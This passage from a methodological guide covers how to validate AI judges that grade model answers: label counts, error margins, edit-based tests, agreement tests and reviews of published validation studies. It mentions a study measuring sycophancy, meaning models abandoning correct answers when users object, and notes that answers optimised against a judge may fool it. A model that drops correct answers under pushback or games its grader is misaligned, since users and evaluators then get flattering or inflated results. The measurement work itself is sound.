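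At least two qualified people label each answer independently, without seeing the judge's verdict or the name of the model. In the MT-Bench study, people were sometimes willing to change their choice after seeing GPT-4's explanation, so labellers who see the verdict may make the judge look more accurate than it is. The evaluator records how often the labellers disagree, settles those cases by majority or discussion, and counts the judge's two kinds of error for each candidate model. Norman and colleagues also recommend running the judge at least three times with caching off, since stored replies would make any judge look perfectly repeatable.

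### How many labels are enough

Take the earlier sample of 200 labelled answers, in which the judge passed 12 of the 40 wrong answers (30%) and failed eight of the 160 correct ones (5%). For a rate $p$ measured on $n$ answers, the 95% margin of error is approximately

$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The margin of error is 3.4 points for the false rejection rate and 14 points for the false acceptance rate, which was measured on only 40 wrong answers. The judge might therefore accept anywhere from 16% to 44% of wrong answers.

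The table shows how many labels the evaluator needs to estimate a 30% false acceptance rate more precisely.

| Wrong answers in the sample | Margin of error | Labels needed if the candidate is right 80% of the time | Labels needed if it is right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | ±28 points | 50 | 200 |
| 40 | ±14 | 200 | 800 |
| 100 | ±9 | 500 | 2,000 |
| 320 | ±5 | 1,600 | 6,400 |

Strong candidates therefore need the most labels. If 200 labels are split across five models, each model contributes only about eight wrong answers, and the judge's false acceptance rate for each model has a margin of error of 32 points. A study of that size can reveal a very bad judge, but it can't show that the judge treats the five models alike.

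The judge's bias is easier to estimate than its false acceptance rate, because every labelled answer contributes to the estimate. In the example the bias is +2 points, with a margin of about 4.4, so the judge could be doing anything from understating the score by about two points to overstating it by about six. This estimate is too uncertain to rank models three points apart.

Even if the judge passes none of the 40 wrong answers, its actual false acceptance rate could be about 7%, because a judge with that rate would pass none of them about 5% of the time.

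Labeling more of the answers that the judge failed, in order to find more wrong ones, doesn't reduce the margin of error on the false acceptance rate, because the wrong answers that the judge accepted are all among those it passed. If the evaluator splits the 200 labels equally between passed and failed answers and weights the results by group size, the margin is about 15 points, no better than with a simple random sample.

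### Choosing which answers to label

When experts charge by the hour, the evaluator may be able to afford only 20 or 30 labels, and a random sample that small can be very unrepresentative. Unell, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Metric Match*, use other language models to pick a better one. Their method estimates how strongly a judge's ratings correlate with people's, in five steps:

1. The judge and several other models rate every answer.
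2. A program calculates the average correlation between the judge and the other models over the whole set.
3. It draws 20 random subsets of the size that the evaluator can afford to label.
4. It keeps the subset in which the correlation between the judge and the other models is closest to the value for the whole set.
5. People label that subset, and the evaluator calculates the judge's correlation with them.

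The method assumes that a subset representative of the judge's agreement with other models is also representative of its agreement with people. Unell and colleagues tested this with five models as judges and 15 sets of human ratings, using 5 to 50 labels. The average error of the estimate was 18.7% lower than with random samples, and the method needed 32.5% fewer labels for the same error. These two figures are consistent, since error usually falls with the square root of the number of labels. In their medical example, experts cost $500 an hour and take five minutes per label, so using 25 labels instead of 50 saves $1,041.67.

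In a single trial, however, the chosen subset beat a random one only 53.8% of the time. The method probably helps mainly by avoiding the worst samples. Its advantage shrinks as the number of labels grows. With 50 labels, it beat random selection in 46.5% to 52.8% of single trials, depending on the correlation measure.

Metric Match is suited to deciding early whether a judge is promising enough to justify a full study, but it doesn't replace the random sample of 200. A judge's scores can correlate perfectly with people's even if it marks every answer ten points too low, and Unell and colleagues warn against treating their estimate as a measure of accuracy. The chosen subset also isn't a simple random sample, so the usual margin of error doesn't apply.

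### Testing the judge with edited answers

An evaluator who needs more wrong answers can make them by editing correct ones. Suppose people have marked "The largest city in Ohio is Columbus" as correct. The judge's verdict should stay the same if the evaluator rewrites the answer as "Columbus is Ohio's largest city", and it should change if the evaluator replaces "Columbus" with "Cincinnati".

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, point out that earlier tests of judges mostly used harmless edits, such as a new format or extra length. They measure both kinds of response. If $J(x)$ is the verdict on answer $x$ and $T(x)$ is the edited answer, then

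$$S=\Pr[J(T(x))=J(x)]\ \text{ for harmless edits}$$

$$R=\Pr[J(T(x))\neq J(x)]\ \text{ for edits that alter correctness}$$

A judge that passes everything has an $S$ of 1 and an $R$ of 0, while one that changes its verdict after any edit has an $S$ of 0 and an $R$ of 1. A high value on only one measure therefore doesn't show that a judge works. A simple average of the two doesn't either, because it gives both of these useless judges 0.5.

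Chen and colleagues tested whether judges notice when a scientific statement claims more than its evidence supports. Some edits to the statements widened the claim, for instance from one river basin to all basins, and others made it more certain, for instance by deleting "may". One family of models wrote the edits and a different family checked them. Three people then decided whether the new version overstated the evidence, without knowing which version was edited. The final test used 246 of the 288 edits meant to change correctness and 96 of the 190 meant to be harmless.

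Most of the rejected harmless edits made the statement longer. The annotators often disagreed about whether the extra words changed the claim, so Chen and colleagues excluded both types of lengthening edit. The results therefore don't show whether the judges prefer long answers.

Each judge gave a graded score, and the researchers chose a cut-off for each judge so that at least 90% of its verdicts stayed the same under harmless edits.

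| Judge | Verdict unchanged after a harmless edit | Verdict changed after an edit that altered correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 91.7% | 56.1% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 30B | 90.6% | 44.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 96.8% | 40.8% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 95.8% | 30.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90.6% | 24.5% |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | 97.9% | 16.8% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 97.9% | 9.3% |
| Average | 94.5% | 31.9% |

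$S$ averages 0.945 and $R$ averages 0.319, so the judges missed about two thirds of the changes that mattered. They noticed 38.3% of the edits that widened a claim and 26.2% of those that made it more certain. They noticed removed hedges least often, 21.0% of the time.

Part of the gap comes from the scoring. A judge may lower its score when a statement gets slightly worse, but not by enough to cross the cut-off. Judges that use only a few grades also allow few cut-offs, which may be why GLM and Llama were far stricter than the 90% requirement. All seven judges are small or inexpensive models, and a frontier model might do better.

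The 0.319 is also a poor guide to how judges handle factual questions. A judge given the reference answer "Columbus" should detect the error in "Cincinnati" far more easily than a missing "may". The evaluator can still apply the same method to factual questions by changing names, dates and units in answers that people have already marked correct, or by adding a second answer that contradicts the first. Someone can then check that each edit had the intended effect. These tests can't replace the random sample, because a strong model's real mistakes may be more plausible than the edited ones.

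### Labels that a much simpler rule can predict

High agreement with a set of labels is less impressive if a program that ignores the content can also predict them. Chen and colleagues trained simple predictors to guess which of two responses a benchmark labels as better, using only surface features such as length, punctuation and formatting. Random guessing would be right half the time, while the best predictors were right on 67.4% of pairs from MT-Bench, 62.4% from RewardBench and 54.7% from RM-Bench, which deliberately varies the style of its responses.

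RewardBench tried to control for length by making the better response no longer than the worse one. As a result, a judge that always chose the shorter response would be right on 59.7% of the released pairs, which is better than chance.

These results change the baseline for a judge's agreement with people. On MT-Bench, the surface predictor comes within about 14 points of the 81% agreement between two people. This doesn't show that the labels are wrong, since people may have good reasons to prefer a well-formatted answer. The predictors had also learned from other labels in the same set, which a judge normally doesn't see.

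For the history and geography benchmark, the evaluator can run the same kind of check by measuring how often a few trivial graders agree with the human labels. One could pass every answer, and another could pass every answer below a certain length. If either agrees with the labels almost as often as the judge does, the judge's agreement rate is weak evidence that it is checking facts.

### Deciding whether the judge can replace a person

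Human annotators also make mistakes, so a judge's error rates alone don't show whether it is good enough. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a statistical test of whether a judge can replace a human annotator, which needs only a modest labelled sample. The test leaves out one annotator at a time and compares how well the judge and that annotator each match the remaining annotators. If the judge matches them about as well as the omitted annotators do, the evaluator has grounds for using it in place of a person.

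The test needs the same people to label every item, which is often impractical. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement. It repeatedly resamples the items, draws a fixed-size panel of human labels for each one, and replaces one label in the panel with the judge's. It then compares agreement within these mixed panels with agreement within the all-human panels. The judge passes if the data show that substituting its label doesn't make agreement meaningfully worse. Models passed in about half of the real-world setups, and whether they passed depended most on the task.

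Either test can be too easy if the people hardly agree, as with the markers of the physics essays.

A pass also supports replacing one person on a panel, but not the whole panel. When people make independent mistakes, the majority vote of three is right more often than any one of them, so a judge only as good as one person does worse alone than the panel does.

Some studies set their own rule for accepting a judge. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), three reviewers checked whether answers met the grading criteria on 159 items, three from each of 53 diseases or conditions. They did not see each other's labels or the judge's. The researchers scored each reviewer against the other two, with a fourth physician deciding when those two disagreed. This is fairer than scoring reviewers against a majority that includes their own vote.

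The judge could qualify if its score reached the lower quartile of the reviewers' scores or if its 95% interval included their average. The interval rule is easier to meet in a small study, because fewer items give a wider interval, which is more likely to include the average. In the AltRA-Test, by contrast, a small sample makes it harder to show that the judge is no worse than a person.

### What real validation studies tested

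Published validation studies cover from a few dozen to tens of thousands of responses. HealthBench, OpenAI's 2025 benchmark of health conversations, uses a judge to decide whether a response meets criteria such as recommending emergency care. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025) used GPT-4o to count the factual errors of models trained to sound warmer. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026) used Qwen 2.5 7B to measure sycophancy, defined as how often a model adopts a user's answer after the user objects. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) used Claude models to judge whether answers fit a historical context between 1831 and 1930.

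| Study | Material | People who labelled it | Judge's result | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 29,511 responses | Physicians, about two per response | Macro-F1 of 0.709 | 0.728 on a small subset |
| Warmth | 235 responses | Two | 90.2% and 86.0% agreement | 95.7% |
| Sycophancy | 48 responses, 38 analysed | Four | 82.9% agreement with the majority | 77.6% |
| Historical answers, pass or fail | Known wrong answers for 520 questions, pairs of good answers for 72 | Labels set in advance | Error rates of 2.7% and 4.2% | None measured |
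| Historical answers, ranking | 90 pairs | Six, two per pair | 68.9% agreement | 66.7% |

HealthBench's macro-F1 gives equal weight to the criteria that a response met and those it didn't. For each class, F1 is

$$F_1=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}$$

where $TP$ counts the cases that the judge correctly put in the class, $FP$ those it wrongly put there and $FN$ those it missed. Macro-F1 is the average of the two values. The judge in the first worked example, with 90% agreement, has a macro-F1 of about 0.84. A judge that passes every answer has 80% agreement but a macro-F1 of only 0.44. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, uses the measure for this reason. Like kappa, it still depends on the mix of right and wrong answers, and it doesn't show in which direction the judge errs.

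HealthBench's result of 0.709 is very precise because it is based on 60,896 physician grades. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), which assesses Google's AI-written answers to medical searches, reran the judge on 3,000 rows of the same data and got 0.707. But a large sample doesn't remove disagreement between physicians. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version of the benchmark, reports a score of 0.728 between physicians on 52 of the original cases. Its English-language judges scored 0.667 to 0.674 on the same cases. So 0.709 is closer to human performance than it looks.

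In the Japanese study, two physicians agreed on 75.6% of 911 criteria. If their mistakes were independent and equally frequent, each was right on about 86% of the criteria, so even a perfect judge would agree with either one only about 86% of the time. The physicians' overall scores for the same response differed by 0.235 on average, on a scale with a maximum of 1, so a single HealthBench score is weak evidence of one response's quality.

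The physicians' labels also cover only 34 criteria, each shared by many conversations. When *Does the Citation Matter?* used the judge on its own material, 85% of the 41,180 criteria had each been written for a single conversation. The large validation set contains no direct evidence about how well the judge scores criteria of that kind.

For the warmth study, two of the researchers labelled 235 responses using the judge's criteria. Agreement was high, but the judge agreed with each rater less often than the raters agreed with each other. The raters agreed on 95.7% of responses (disagreeing on about ten), while the judge agreed with one rater on 90.2% (disagreeing on 23) and with the other on 86.0% (disagreeing on 33). Because there were only two possible verdicts, these counts imply that the judge contradicted both raters on about 23 responses and sided with the same rater nearly every time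 the two differed.

The prompt told the judge to pass a response if any part of it agreed with the correct answer. The raters followed the same lenient rule, so the study shows how well the judge applied the rule, not whether the rule was good. Ibrahim and colleagues sampled responses partly by outcome, which is a good way to test both kinds of error, and their kappa of 0.917 implies that about half of the labelled responses were wrong. But the original models were wrong on only 4% to 35% of responses, depending on the task, so the agreement rates would need reweighting to describe all the responses.

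The study's main result is that warm models had an error rate 7.4 percentage points higher than the original models. A judge with the same bias for both groups would barely change this difference. The sample included both groups, so measuring the judge's error rate on each would have been a better check than one overall agreement rate.

The sycophancy study relies on the same argument with far less data. Four people labelled 48 responses, eight from each of six versions of the experiment, without seeing the judge's verdicts. The researchers left out ten responses that had been cut off and three on which the labellers split evenly. The judge matched the majority on 29 of the remaining 35 (83%, with a 95% interval of about 67% to 92%).

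Gupta and colleagues report that almost all the judge's mistakes were correct responses marked incorrect. They say this happened at a similar rate in every version, so the bias should largely cancel when they compare versions. But the judge made only six mistakes across six versions, too few to show that the rates are similar. The researchers reasonably dropped the cut-off responses from the validation, because the labellers barely agreed on them (a kappa of 0.14). Those responses still counted in the main experiment and could have affected the comparison between versions, but the researchers tested this separately and found almost no effect.

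Underwood and colleagues tested the judge on answers whose quality they already knew. On 520 of the benchmark's questions, the judge compares a model's answer with one from a historical text, without being told which is which. The model passes if the judge rates its answer at least as good. To measure false acceptance, they paired each historical answer with answers that people had marked as wrong. The judge failed to prefer the historical answer in 2.7% of trials. To measure false rejection, they used 72 questions with two good answers, where the judge should have declared a tie. It preferred one of them in 8.4% of trials. Half of those preferences would favour the model's answer, which would still pass, so the false rejection rate is 4.2%.

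These tests require few new labels, so evaluators can easily repeat them with another judge. The 2.7% error rate is probably too low, because the researchers calculated it after moving every question on which the judge had failed more than a quarter of the trials to a different scoring method. Some of the remaining questions would have stayed only because the judge happened to do well in those trials. Moving questions that the judge can't grade was sensible, but fresh trials on the remaining questions would give a fairer estimate.

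Answers to the harder questions get partial credit, based on comparisons with several good and bad answers. To check those scores, six readers ranked 90 pairs of answers, with two readers for each pair. The readers agreed with each other on 66.7% of the pairs and with the automated ranking 68.9% of the time. The researchers had deliberately included many close pairs, so they also estimated how agreement changed with the gap in scores. When two models are ten points apart, a reader prefers the higher-scoring model's answer about 55% of the time. Gaps below 11 points could be due to chance, so GPT-5.6's 71.7 and GPT-5.4's 68.0 are indistinguishable, while GPT-4.1's 44.0 is clearly lower. Few benchmarks report how large a gap must be for people to notice it.

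### When to repeat the study

A validation result applies to one version of the judge, one prompt and one group of candidate models. The evaluator should record all three, along with the settings and the grading rules. Norman and colleagues warn that a company can update a model without announcing it or changing its name. The evaluator should therefore use a dated version where one exists and periodically regrade a fixed set of labelled answers. If more verdicts change than usually do between two runs of the same judge, the model may have been updated.

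When only the judge or the prompt changes, the old labels remain useful because they describe the answers. The new judge can grade the same 200 answers in minutes. But an evaluator who tries 20 prompts on those answers and keeps the best one needs a new set of labeled answers to measure its error rates, for the same reason that the trial answers can't be used to measure them.

New candidate models need new labels, because the old ones show only how well the judge scores the earlier models' answers. A judge that performs well on ordinary answers may still fail on answers that have been optimised to get high scores from it.
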